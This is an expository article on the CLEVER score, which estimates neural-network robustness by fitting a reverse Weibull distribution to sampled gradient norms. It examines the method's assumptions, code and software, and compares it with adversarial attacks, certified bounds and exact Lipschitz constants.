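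If a quantity takes its largest value L with positive probability p, its sample maximum has no non-degenerate limit. The chance that n draws include L is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to 1 as n grows. If p is 1%, the maximum of 1,024 draws is almost certainly L, and no extrapolation is needed. If p is one in a million, a sample of the same size misses L about 99.9% of the time. The observed maxima then reflect only the values below L, and their distribution need not have L as its endpoint.

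Even when a reverse Weibull limit exists, the sample may be too small to show it. *Why does Monte Carlo fail to work properly in high-dimensional optimization problems?* (2016) constructs a function on a ball of radius 100 with a local minimum of −0.5 on one side and a global minimum of −1 on the other. Only points in a thin cap around the global minimum reveal it. In 15 dimensions, a random point lands in that cap with probability about 10⁻¹⁵, so an estimate based on the smallest sampled values comes out close to −0.5. Choosing a different distribution family would not correct this, because the sample contains no points from the cap.

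### Block maxima and exceedances over a threshold

The block maxima method, one of two standard ways to fit the theory to data, divides the sample into blocks of equal size, keeps the largest value of each and fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima. The fitting is usually done by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that give the observed maxima the highest probability density. When the fitted distribution is a reverse Weibull, its location parameter is the estimate of L.

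With 100,000 draws, one could form 100 blocks of 1,000 or 1,000 blocks of 100. Larger blocks bring the distribution of the maxima closer to the limit distribution but leave fewer maxima to fit. The block maxima method also discards every value except the largest in each block, even one that exceeds the maxima of most other blocks.

The threshold method keeps all values above a high level u. Under the same conditions as before, the excess x = Y − u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, whose distribution function is

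H(x) = 1 − (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ), with scale σ > 0.

The shape parameter γ is the same as in the generalized extreme value distribution. If it is negative, the distribution ends at an excess of −σ/γ, so the estimated endpoint is u − σ/γ. In the example with L = 1 and c = 10, a threshold of 0.5 gives σ = 0.05 and γ = −0.1, which give the correct endpoint of 1. With the same σ, an estimate of −0.05 for γ would move the endpoint to 1.5.

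A bounded quantity cannot have a positive γ. But Junike and Oesting note that common estimators often fail to return a negative value, and without one there is no finite endpoint to report. They developed an estimator of γ that is always negative and tried it on a neural network that prices options, a type of financial contract, from five contract details. They drew 100 test sets of 100,000 contracts each and set the threshold at an error of about a third of a US cent. From a single test set, they estimated the probability of a larger error at 0.26%; the true value was 0.25%. The estimates remained accurate for larger errors, down to probabilities of about 0.01%. Below that, they became unreliable because they depended on the estimated endpoint, which was uncertain. Endpoints are considerably harder to estimate than how often rare values occur.

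Choosing the threshold involves the same compromise as choosing the block size. A high threshold makes the approximation more accurate but leaves fewer values to estimate from. Hall (1982), in *On Estimating the Endpoint of a Distribution*, showed that estimators that use more of the upper values as the sample grows do better than those limited to a fixed number.

Maximum likelihood also works poorly when there are few extremes. One reason is that the reverse Weibull density becomes infinite at the endpoint when c < 1, so the likelihood grows without bound as the location moves down towards the largest observation, and it has no maximum. Hall and Wang (1999), in *Estimating the end-point of a probability distribution using minimum-distance methods*, developed an alternative that is well defined much more often when extremes are few.

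### From a function's minimum to its steepest slope

Optimization researchers used these ideas long before anyone applied them to neural networks. In 1981, Laurens de Haan showed how to estimate the minimum of a function from its values at random points. The same method works for a maximum, because negating a function turns its maximum into a minimum. *Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points*, which treats a more general problem, describes his setting as uniform sampling of a function with a unique minimum point.

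De Haan's method derives the shape from geometry instead of estimating it from the sample. Near a smooth minimum, a function of k variables typically rises with the square of the distance from the minimum. The points whose values lie within e of the minimum therefore form an ellipsoid with width proportional to √e and volume proportional to e^(k/2). A uniformly sampled point falls in this ellipsoid with probability proportional to its volume, so c = k/2. The shortfall formula predicts an error proportional to n^(−2/k). For a class of functions evaluated at points drawn uniformly from a ball, *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) proves that the expected error shrinks at least this fast.

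With the shape known, two sampled values are enough for a confidence interval. Let m₁ and m₂ be the smallest and second-smallest values, and let m* be the unknown minimum. de Carvalho (2011), in *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*, sketches the argument. As the sample grows, the probability that (m₁ − m*)/(m₂ − m₁) is at most x approaches (x/(1 + x))^c. The unknown scale cancels in this ratio, so nothing remains to estimate. Solving for the x that gives a probability of 1 − p leads to the interval from

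m₁ − (m₂ − m₁) / ((1 − p)^(−2/k) − 1)

up to m₁, which contains the minimum with a probability approaching 1 − p. For a function of two variables, the 90% interval extends 9 times the gap m₂ − m₁ below the smallest value, and the 99% interval extends 99 times the gap. With 20 variables, even the 90% interval extends 94 times the gap.

De Carvalho tried the method on six functions of two variables, averaging the intervals over 1,000 trials. For the Beale function, whose minimum is 0, samples of 10,000 points gave an average 90% interval from −0.041 to 0.005. The Easom function is almost flat apart from one narrow hole of depth 1. Its average interval ran from −2.33 to −0.33 with 10,000 points, and from −1.29 to −0.96 with 500,000.

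G. R. Wood and B. P. Zhang applied extreme value theory to the Lipschitz constant in 1996. Many global optimization algorithms need this constant in order to rule out regions where the minimum cannot lie. A common approach had been to multiply the largest observed slope by a safety factor, but for some functions no fixed factor is large enough. Wood and Zhang replaced the factor with a fitted distribution. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, set out the procedure for a function h:

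1. Draw n random pairs of points x and y, and compute the slope |h(x) − h(y)| / |x − y| of each pair.
2. Keep the largest of the n slopes.
3. Repeat the first two steps m times to obtain m largest slopes.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to them by maximum likelihood, and take its location parameter as the Lipschitz constant.

The method is still in use. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) recommends it for estimating the Lipschitz constant of an unknown system from recorded data. Knuth and colleagues, who plan robot movements, check the reverse Weibull assumption with a goodness-of-fit test, and their algorithm reports failure if the test rejects the fit. They also point out that the theorem describes only the limit as n goes to infinity.

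Wood and Zhang worked with functions of one variable, the easiest case. If the function is smooth and has a single steepest point inside the interval, the slope between a pair of points comes within e of the maximum only when both points lie within about √e of the steepest point. The probability of this is proportional to √e · √e = e, so c = 1, the most favourable row of the table above.

With d variables, each of the two points lands close enough with a probability proportional to e^(d/2). The line between them must also run almost parallel to the steepest gradient, which adds a factor of e^((d−1)/2). The shape is then (3d − 1)/2, or 14.5 for ten variables. In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved a guarantee on the largest slope in a sample that weakens similarly as variables are added. By their bound, reducing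 the error tenfold takes 10 times as many points with one variable and 100,000 times as many with three.

Weng and colleagues kept the reverse Weibull fit but replaced the slopes between pairs of points with gradient norms at single points. A gradient norm measures the slope in the steepest direction at its point, so that direction does not have to be sampled by chance. If the gradient norm has a single smooth peak inside the ball, which is not guaranteed for a neural network, the shape parameter falls from (3d − 1)/2 to d/2.

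## How is the CLEVER score computed?

Weng and colleagues compute a CLEVER score by dividing the margin at the input by an estimate of the largest gradient norm nearby. They sample gradients at random points there in batches, keep the largest norm from each batch and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. They use the fitted distribution's right endpoint, given by its location parameter, as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant L.

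### The algorithm

A targeted score measures robustness against one target class j. The user chooses the network, the input, a norm p, a radius R, the number of batches N_b and the number of points per batch N_s.

```
TARGETED SCORE (f, x0, c, j, N_b, N_s, p, R)
    g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x)
    q = the dual of p, from 1/p + 1/q = 1
    S = empty list
    repeat N_b times:
        draw N_s points uniformly from the p-norm ball of radius R around x0
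        compute ‖∇g(x)‖_q at each point by backpropagation
        add the largest of these N_s norms to S
    a = location of the reverse Weibull distribution fitted to S
    return the smaller of g(x0)/a and R

UNTARGETED SCORE
    return the smallest targeted score over all classes j other than c
```

At each random point, one run of the network and one backpropagation give the whole gradient of the margin. The dual norm reduces this gradient to a single number. The scores f_c and f_j are the network's raw outputs, not the probabilities that many classifiers compute from them. The gradients of the raw outputs are usually larger and more stable, according to a comment in Weng and Zhang's sampling program, *estimate_gradient_norm.py* (2017).

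Suppose an image of a "3" has a margin of 2.5 against "8", the largest gradient norm in the whole sample is 1.6, and the fitted location is 2.0. The score is 2.5/2.0 = 1.25. Without the extrapolation, it would be 2.5/1.6 = 1.56. If the fitted location were 0.4, the ratio would be 6.25, and with R = 5 the cap would reduce the score to 5.

The untargeted score can use the same random points for every rival class. But each rival's margin needs its own backpropagation, so the computation grows with the number of classes. To reduce it, the README of the authors' code repository, huanzhang12's *CLEVER*, suggests computing only the score against the runner-up, which is usually one of the easiest classes to reach.

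The averages in the paper suggest that this shortcut makes a network look more robust than the full calculation does. On all eight MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the average ℓ2 score against the runner-up was 1.2 to 2.7 times the average untargeted score. The comparison is rough because the runner-up average covers 500 images and the untargeted average only 100. Part of the gap may also come from sampling error, because the untargeted score is the smallest of nine estimates, which is likely to be one that came out too low.

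### Drawing points from the ball

Uniform sampling from an ℓ∞ ball is simple because the ball is a cube. Each input entry gets its own random change, drawn uniformly between −R and R.

An ℓ2 ball takes more care, because its entries are not independent: a large change in one leaves less room for the others. Wicklin (2016), in *Generate points uniformly inside a d-dimensional ball*, gives a short program for it, which works as follows:

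1. Draw d independent values from a standard normal distribution.
2. Divide the resulting vector by its length. This gives a uniformly random direction, because the joint density of the d values depends only on the length of the vector.
3. Draw U uniformly between 0 and 1, and multiply the vector by R·U^(1/d).

The root in the last step gives the distances from the centre the same distribution as those of points drawn uniformly from the ball. A ball of radius t fills a fraction (t/R)^d of the ball of radius R, so a uniform point should lie within t of the centre with that probability. The sampled distance R·U^(1/d) is at most t exactly when U is at most (t/R)^d, which has the same probability because U is uniform on [0, 1].

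In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. With R = 5 and the 784 entries of an MNIST image, half of all uniform points lie more than 4.995 from x₀. Even the nearest of 512,000 points would typically be about 4.92 away. The untargeted ℓ2 scores of the four MNIST networks averaged less than 0.9, so a uniform sample would contain no gradients from points that close to x₀. If the margin were steepest there, the sample would miss the largest gradients.

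Another drawback of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 5 is that almost none of its points are valid images. A change drawn uniformly between −5 and 5 pushes a pixel out of range 90% of the time.

The sampling program in the repository does not sample uniformly, which avoids both problems. In its ℓ2 setting, it draws a random vector of length about 1, multiplies it by a random factor between 0 and 3, adds the result to the image x₀ and clips every pixel to the valid range. Before clipping, the distances from x₀ are spread almost evenly between 0 and 3. In its ℓ∞ setting, the factor is always 0.1.

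Sampled points can be kept within the valid pixel range because extreme value theory doesn't require uniform sampling. It requires independent draws from one distribution that can produce points arbitrarily close to the steepest one. However, the score then covers only perturbations that keep every pixel in range, and the sampled region is smaller than the ball of radius 5 described in the paper.

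The program also computes all three gradient norms at each point, so one sample yields an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ score. By default, it samples points from the ℓ2 ball. An ℓ∞ ball of radius r fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r√d, so an ℓ2 radius of 3 covers ℓ∞ scores up to 3/28 ≈ 0.107 on MNIST and 0.054 on CIFAR-10. A larger ℓ∞ score would include some perturbations outside the sampled region.

### Fitting the distribution

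The sampling stage leaves one maximum per batch. Maximum likelihood then looks for the location a, scale b and shape c that maximize the sum of

ln c − c ln b + (c − 1) ln(a − y) − ((a − y)/b)^c

over all batch maxima y, where a must be larger than every y. No formula gives the solution, so a program has to search for it.

In *clever.py*, Weng and Zhang (2017) use the fitting routine from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. The routine fits the ordinary Weibull distribution, which has a smallest possible value instead of a largest one, so the program first reverses the sign of the maxima. It also shifts and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to search for the best parameters. The search uses the Nelder–Mead method, which compares the likelihood at a few parameter settings and moves step by step towards better ones.

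According to comments in the program, this search can end at poor values if the initial guess for the shape is far from the true value. The program therefore runs the search from seven initial shapes between 0.1 and 100 and keeps the fit with the highest p-value in a goodness-of-fit test, which may not be the fit with the highest likelihood.

The search can also drift toward very large values of all three parameters, because a reverse Weibull distribution with a large shape is almost a Gumbel distribution. To prevent this, the program adds a penalty of 0.01c² to the negative log-likelihood, which the search minimizes.

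Weng and Zhang call this regularization very small, but it affects the fit at the relevant shapes. The penalty is 1 for c = 10 and 4 for c = 20. To outweigh the difference of 3, the likelihood under c = 20 must be about 20 times the likelihood under c = 10. If the gradient norm of an MNIST network had a single smooth peak inside the ball, the true shape would be d/2 = 392 and its penalty would exceed 1,500, so the program would return a much smaller shape. A smaller shape puts the endpoint closer to the observed maxima. This lowers the estimate of L and raises the score, making networks look more robust.

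If none of the seven fits reaches a p-value of 0.001, the program uses the largest sampled norm instead of extrapolating, which is likely to make the score too high.

The last step also differs from the published algorithm, because *clever.py* prints the margin divided by the location estimate without capping it at the sampling radius. This could matter for one MNIST network, whose ℓ2 score against the least likely class averaged 3.31 in the paper. If that figure came from gradients sampled within a radius of 3, the average score exceeded the radius.

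### Published settings and running time

Weng and colleagues report using 500 batches of 1,024 points and R = 5 throughout, which means 512,000 gradients for each image and target class. They timed one batch on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017. The other columns follow by multiplication:

| Network | One batch | 50 batches | 500 batches | 100 images, 3 targets each, 500 batches |
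|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.9 s | 2.4 min | 24 min | 5.0 days |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 s | 4.2 min | 42 min | 8.7 days |
| Inception-v3 | 8.9 s | 7.4 min | 74 min | 15.5 days |

The last column matches the size of the paper's ImageNet experiments, which would have taken about 29 days on a single GPU. Untargeted scores are impractical for ImageNet at these settings because it has 1,000 classes. Computing one for a single image would take about 17 days on MobileNet and 51 days on Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues computed untargeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each.

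Most networks seem to need fewer batches than the published settings use. Weng and colleagues recomputed the ℓ2 scores with 50, 100, 250 and 500 batches. They found that 50 or 100 were usually enough for a reasonably accurate estimate on the three ImageNet networks. Changing the number of batches barely affected the scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one exception. For everyday use, they suggest starting with a few batches and doubling the number until the score stops changing.

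The exception was an MNIST network with bounded ReLU units, whose output has an upper limit as well as a lower limit of zero. Weng and colleagues found that additional batches improved the estimate for this network, and they recommend a larger sample. Even 500 batches were not enough. The network's average score was 3.31, but an attack on the same images needed an average perturbation of only 2.35, so at least some of the scores were too high to be lower bounds.

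A score can be wrong even if it stays the same as batches are added. More batches show more precisely how the maxima of 1,024 points are distributed, but they do not make each maximum larger. If 1,024 points are too few for the maxima to follow their limiting distribution, the fitted endpoint can settle at the wrong value. This can also happen if the steepest gradients occupy a tiny part of the ball. Samples of 51,200 and 512,000 points would both almost certainly miss a region that contains one point in a billion, so the two scores would agree. Varying the number of points per batch would test whether 1,024 is too few, but the paper reports no such experiment.

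### An example: the bustard image

The repository includes a worked example on a photograph of a bustard, the first ImageNet image that the program selects with its default random seed. The example uses a ResNet-50 and samples 51,200 gradients (100 batches of 512 points), a tenth of the number used in the paper.

For comparison, the authors ran the attack of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which they describe as the strongest ℓ2 attack at the time, against the same three target classes:

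| Target class | ℓ2 CLEVER score | Attack distance | Score as a share of attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptarmigan (runner-up) | 0.132 | 0.160 | 83% |
| Pay-phone (random) | 0.612 | 0.820 | 75% |
| Chickadee (least likely) | 0.644 | 0.853 | 76% |

The ptarmigan, another ground-living bird, is by far the easiest target by both measures, and the other two targets are also in the same order. Each score is smaller than the corresponding attack distance, which is consistent with the scores being lower bounds on the minimum perturbation. If they are valid lower bounds, the attack distance is at most about a third larger than the true minimum for each target. The example cannot confirm that they are valid, because the attack may have missed a perturbation smaller than the score.

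The ℓ∞ scores for the same image are 0.0006 for the ptarmigan, 0.0024 for the pay-phone and 0.0029 for the chickadee. An image file with 8 bits per colour channel has 256 brightness levels, which are 0.0039 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. All three scores are smaller than one step, so even if they are correct, they don't rule out an adversarial image that differs from the original by a single brightness level per pixel.

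### Software

IBM hosts a copy of the authors' repository as CLEVER-Robustness-Score, and huanzhang12 says the aim is to keep the two in sync. The README lists only TensorFlow 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 as tested versions, and its latest news entry is from October 2018, so the code is more useful as a record of the method than as current software.

The maintained option for computing the score is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python library. As of June 2026, its latest version was 1.20.1, released in July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. The Linux Foundation's project health page, LFX Insights' *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, lists it as active, with three active maintainers but a slow pace of development. Networks built for the original CLEVER code must be converted first, because ART 1.20.0 dropped support for TensorFlow 1 (NewReleases'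 *ART 1.20.0*).

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) computes targeted scores with `clever_t` and untargeted scores with `clever_u`. Its documentation, *art.metrics*, gives no default for the number of batches, the batch size, the radius or the norm, which can be ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Users have to choose all four, so a score computed with ART is hard to interpret unless these choices are reported with it.

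ART does have defaults for two other settings. Its search for the Weibull parameters starts from a shape of 1, whereas the original program tries seven starting shapes because a poor one can spoil the fit. The pool factor defaults to 10, which changes the sampling because ART creates a pool of random points ten times the size of one batch and draws every batch from it.

With the published settings, the pool holds 10,240 points instead of 512,000, so the batches overlap. The steepest point in the pool appears in roughly one batch in ten, which makes it the maximum in about 50 of the 500 batches. The 500 maxima take only about 45 different values, yet the fit treats them as 500 independent observations. Drawing more batches from the same pool adds no new points, so a stable score is even weaker evidence of accuracy here than in the original program.

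Raising the pool factor to the number of batches enlarges the pool to 512,000 points, but for ImageNet images a pool that large takes up about 308 gigabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers.

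## How do the estimates compare with attacks and with exact values?

An attack can show that a CLEVER score is too high but not that it is right, because the score is meant to lie below the minimum adversarial perturbation and the distance of any successful attack lies at or above it. On a few very small networks, researchers have computed the exact minimum perturbation or the exact local Lipschitz constant L. In most of these comparisons, the average score was below the average attack distance, but the estimates of L used to compute the scores could be far too low.

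### The 2018 experiment

Weng and colleagues tested the score on eleven image classifiers: four for MNIST digits, four for CIFAR-10 photographs and three for ImageNet. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 groups each contained a network with one hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN) and two versions of the CNN, each with a different defence against adversarial examples. One defence, defensive distillation, retrains the network with the original network's class probabilities as labels. The other uses bounded ReLU units. The ImageNet classifiers were Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and MobileNet.

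The targeted tests used 500 test images for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network and 100 for each ImageNet network, leaving out images that the network misclassified. The three targets for each image were the least likely class according to the network's output, a random class and the second most likely class. The untargeted tests covered 100 images on each of the eight smaller networks.

Weng and colleagues used two attacks to get the upper bounds. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm, and they ran it for 1,000 iterations, or 2,000 on MNIST. The iterative gradient-sign attack changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, so it suits the ℓ∞ norm. They tried eight settings of its strength on each image and kept the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

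Each cell below gives the average ℓ2 distance of the Carlini–Wagner attack, followed by the average ℓ2 CLEVER score. Bold marks cells where the score is larger.

| Network | Untargeted | Runner-up | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 / 0.819 | **1.128 / 1.383** | 2.575 / 1.409 |
| MNIST, CNN | 1.500 / 0.721 | 1.504 / 0.987 | 2.377 / 1.257 |
| MNIST, distilled CNN | 1.548 / 0.865 | 1.542 / 1.330 | 2.644 / 1.532 |
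| MNIST, bounded-ReLU CNN | 1.337 / 0.833 | **1.404 / 1.583** | **2.349 / 3.312** |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 / 0.219 | **0.262 / 0.599** | 1.123 / 0.620 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.195 / 0.072 | 0.188 / 0.123 | 0.836 / 0.156 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled CNN | 0.285 / 0.130 | 0.296 / 0.220 | 2.065 / 0.347 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded-ReLU CNN | 0.159 / 0.045 | 0.152 / 0.052 | 0.407 / 0.140 |
| Inception-v3 | – | 0.287 / 0.234 | 0.628 / 0.524 |
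| ResNet-50 | – | 0.212 / 0.134 | 0.767 / 0.357 |
| MobileNet | – | 0.190 / 0.144 | 0.837 / 0.617 |

The untargeted scores were all smaller than the attack distances on average, but by widely varying amounts. The score was 87% of the attack distance on the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and 28% on the bounded-ReLU CNN for the same images. The gap was larger in ℓ∞, where the untargeted scores were at most about a third of the gradient-sign attack's distance, and often much less.

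### Scores above the distance of a successful attack

When a score exceeds the distance of a successful attack, the estimated lower bound is wrong for that image.

Five of the 33 average scores for targeted ℓ2 attacks exceeded the average attack distance. Three of the five are for the bounded-ReLU network for MNIST, including the one for the random target (a score of 2.565 against an attack distance of 1.923). The other two are for the one-hidden-layer networks with the runner-up as target. When an average score exceeds the average attack distance, the score must be too high for at least one image, but we cannot tell from the averages how many images are affected.

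The scores of the one-hidden-layer networks barely changed with the target class. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 0.620 for the least likely class, 0.597 for a random class and 0.599 for the runner-up, while the attack distance fell from 1.123 to 0.673 to 0.262. The MNIST scores varied just as little, so on both networks the score gave almost no indication that the runner-up is a much easier target than the least likely class.

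For the ImageNet networks, Weng and colleagues counted the individual images whose ℓ2 score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner distance:

| Network | Least likely | Random | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |

They found no such images in ℓ∞, where the scores were much smaller than the attack distances. But the true error rates may be higher than these percentages, because the attack may have missed smaller perturbations.

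The Carlini–Wagner distances were sometimes far above the minimum. On the distilled CIFAR-10 network with the least likely target, they averaged 2.065 in ℓ2, while the gradient-sign attack averaged 1.540 even though it was tuned for ℓ∞. The Carlini–Wagner average was therefore at least a third larger than the true average minimum.

Weng and colleagues read their results more favourably. They call the score accurate for most examples and note that when it was too high on Inception-v3, it exceeded the attack distance by a fairly small amount. They also take the small gaps between the score and the attack distance on most ImageNet images as a sign that the Carlini–Wagner attack is close to optimal.

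That last inference assumes that the scores are valid lower bounds, which is what the comparison was supposed to test. Even with the exact L, the Lipschitz bound usually lies well below the minimum perturbation. A score just below the attack distance could therefore mean either that the bound is unusually tight and the attack nearly optimal, or that the estimate of L is too low by about enough to offset the looseness of the bound.

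### Ranking networks and defences

The attacks and the CLEVER scores often ranked networks differently. This matters because a score that is wrong in size could still be useful for comparing networks if it ranked them correctly. With random targets on ImageNet, ResNet-50 had the largest Carlini–Wagner distance (0.647), followed by MobileNet (0.603) and Inception-v3 (0.595). The CLEVER scores reversed this order, with Inception-v3 first (0.466), then MobileNet (0.439) and ResNet-50 (0.299). This disagreement does not prove the scores wrong, because the attack distances are close together and nobody knows the true order.

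On MNIST, the bounded-ReLU defence raised the average score for the least likely target from 1.257 to 3.312, which suggests a network 2.6 times as robust. The average attack distance fell slightly, from 2.377 to 2.349. The true average minimum is at most 2.349, so the average score of 3.312 is at least 0.96 too high, which is nearly half of the increase. This counts against Weng and colleagues' interpretation of higher scores on defended networks as evidence that the defences work. On CIFAR-10, the score and the attack distance both indicated that bounded ReLU made the network less robust.

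Defensive distillation raised both the score and the attack distance. In the untargeted tests, the average score rose by 20% and the attack distance by 3% on MNIST, and by 81% and 46% on CIFAR-10. Judging by the attack, the score therefore moved in the right direction, but the distilled network was still easy to fool. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.285, spread evenly over the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each entry by 0.005, which is little more than one of the 256 brightness levels.

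Carlini and Wagner had already broken defensive distillation in the 2017 paper that introduced their attack. In a later paper on certified bounds, Weng and colleagues list distillation among the notable defences and add that stronger attacks had shown many of these to be ineffective. The gradient-sign attack could not reach every target on the distilled networks in 50 iterations. It needed 250 on CIFAR-10 and 500 on MNIST, which may be a sign of gradient masking, one difficulty in testing the defence.

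In that later paper, distillation raised the average certified ℓ∞ bound on two MNIST networks by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, depending on the network and target. Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, raised it much more, by a factor of 8 to 14. A larger certified bound does not by itself prove a larger minimum perturbation, since the undefended network's bound may have been looser. But the adversarially trained networks had certified bounds of 0.10 to 0.20, compared with at most 0.05 for the distilled networks.

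### The slope method on the same networks

Weng and colleagues also ran Wood and Zhang's older method, which samples slopes between pairs of points, on the eight smaller networks. All 24 of its average ℓ2 scores exceeded the Carlini–Wagner attack distance, by factors of about 2 to 22. The largest factor was for the bounded-ReLU network on MNIST, where the average score for the least likely target was 52.1 and the attack distance was 2.3. In ℓ∞, several averages exceeded 1, the largest possible change to a pixel.

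A linear margin shows why the method fails in high dimensions. Let v be its gradient and d the number of input entries. The slope between two random points is |v·u|, where u is a random direction of length 1. When d is large, u is almost perpendicular to v, so the slope is typically about ‖v‖/√d. The largest of 1,024 such slopes is about 3.4‖v‖/√d, which is 12% of the true value, ‖v‖, on MNIST and 6% on CIFAR-10. Before any extrapolation, the score would therefore be about 8 times too large on MNIST and 16 times too large on CIFAR-10.

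The published numbers fit this estimate. On the undefended CNNs, the slope scores were about 8 times the CLEVER scores for MNIST and 17 times for CIFAR-10, so sampling gradients was a large improvement.

### Certified bounds and exact distances

The paper on certified bounds compared CLEVER with Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, two methods that can prove a lower bound. Fast-Lin encloses ReLU units between straight lines. Fast-Lip uses the same Lipschitz bound as CLEVER but replaces the estimate of L with a proven upper limit.

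To find this limit, Fast-Lip first determines which units are always on within the ball, which are always off and which are undecided. In a network with one hidden layer, each entry of the gradient is a sum of contributions from the units that are on. The method proceeds as follows:

1. For each gradient entry, add up the contributions of the units that are always on.
2. Add all positive contributions of undecided units to get the highest possible value, and all negative ones to get the lowest.
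3. Keep whichever of these two values is larger in absolute size.
4. Take the dual norm of the resulting list of values as the upper limit on L.

For deeper networks, it repeats the calculation layer by layer.

Suppose the units that are always on contribute (1, 1) to the gradient, and one unit that can be on or off adds (1, −1) when it is on. The true gradient is then either (2, 0) or (1, 1), and its ℓ1 norm is 2 in both cases. Fast-Lip takes the largest value of each entry separately, which is 2 for the first (unit on) and 1 for the second (unit off), so its limit is 3. This limit is valid but too high, because no single input produces both values, and such conflicts become more numerous as networks get deeper.

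Weng and colleagues could compare all the methods with the exact minimum only on MNIST networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer. The following ℓ∞ figures are averages over 100 images:

| Network | Target | CLEVER score | Exact minimum | Score as share of minimum | Attack as share of minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.041 | 57% | 106% |
| 2 layers | Random | 0.043 | 0.078 | 55% | 104% |
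| 2 layers | Least likely | 0.066 | 0.117 | 57% | 105% |
| 3 layers | Runner-up | 0.022 | 0.042 | 53% | 113% |
| 3 layers | Random | 0.039 | 0.068 | 56% | 119% |
| 3 layers | Least likely | 0.057 | 0.104 | 54% | 107% |

The average score was a little over half the true minimum in every case, which Weng and colleagues describe as close. The ratio is at least consistent, and on average the score underestimates robustness rather than overstating it, although individual images could still have scores that are too high. The attack gave a much better estimate of the minimum itself.

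This matters because the original paper suggested that a large gap between the score and an attack may point to a stronger attack that nobody has found yet. On these networks the two differed by almost a factor of two, and nearly all of that gap came from the score being too low.

In ℓ2, the tightest certified method, which solves a series of optimization problems for every layer, proved an average bound larger than the average CLEVER score in four of the six cases. For the two-layer network and random targets, it proved 0.918, while the CLEVER score was 0.843. The proof took 23 seconds per image on one processor core. The method is far too slow for networks of practical size, but it makes the estimate unnecessary where it is feasible.

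On six larger networks, with two to seven layers and 1,024 or 2,048 neurons per layer, the average ℓ∞ CLEVER score for random targets stayed between 48% and 70% of the attack distance. The best certified bound fell from 26% of the attack distance on the shallowest network to about 5% on one of the deepest. The CLEVER scores were 2 to 15 times as large as the certified bounds. They could be valid bounds that the certified methods are too loose to confirm, or some could be too high.

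### Exact Lipschitz constants

Comparing scores with distances mixes two errors, the looseness of the Lipschitz bound and the error in the estimate of L. Jordan and Dimakis isolated the second error by computing L exactly. Their method, LipMIP, writes the forward pass and backpropagation as a single optimization problem. Each ReLU unit gets a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and these variables determine the gradient. A solver searches for the input with the largest gradient norm.

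They trained 20 small networks, with three hidden layers of 20 units each, to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. For each network they chose 20 random ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1. They also tested 20 networks with ten input entries on synthetic data, where each entry could range from 0 to 1. CLEVER used its published settings. The table shows the average error in L:

| Method | Guarantee | MNIST 1 or 7 | Synthetic data |
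|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled gradient norms | never above L | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | none | −37% | +28% |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | never below L | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | never below L | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP (semidefinite programming) | never below L | +114% | +39% |
| Product of layer norms | never below L | +213% | +997% |

On the MNIST networks, an estimate of L that is 37% too low makes the ratio of margin to L about 1.6 times its correct value, so a correct bound of 0.050 would become 0.079. On the synthetic data, the estimate of L was too high, which would lower the ratio by about a fifth. A user who doesn't know L cannot tell whether the estimate is too low or too high.

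The extrapolation contributed little on MNIST. CLEVER evaluated 512 times as many gradients as the simple random sample and fitted a distribution to them, yet its estimate was only five percentage points closer to the true value. Some of that improvement may have come from the additional gradients rather than the fitted distribution.

Fast-Lip was wrong by a similar factor on MNIST, about 1.6, but in the safe direction. It took 0.002 seconds, while CLEVER took 21 seconds and the exact calculation took 69 seconds. CLEVER had a clear advantage over Fast-Lip only on the synthetic data, where Fast-Lip's certified limit was almost five times the true L.

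Jordan and Dimakis repeated the test for ℓ1 perturbations. CLEVER's estimate of L was 38% too low on the MNIST networks for balls of radius 0.1 and 27% too low for radius 0.2. For untrained networks with random weights and 16 input entries, it was 13% too low. They also found that the absolute errors of the estimators grew as they trained a network with two inputs. Tests on untrained networks may therefore make an estimator look better than it is in practice.

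These results help to explain how the scores in the previous comparison could be so low even though CLEVER often underestimates L. If its estimates there were also 37% too low, the correct Lipschitz bound would have been only about 35% of the true minimum, and the error in L would have raised the score to 55%. This is only an illustration, because the networks and balls were different. But a score can stay below the minimum despite a large error in L if the correct bound is far enough below it. If the margin is almost linear, the bound is close to the minimum, and the same error makes the score too high.

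### Attacks and Lipschitz estimates in 2026

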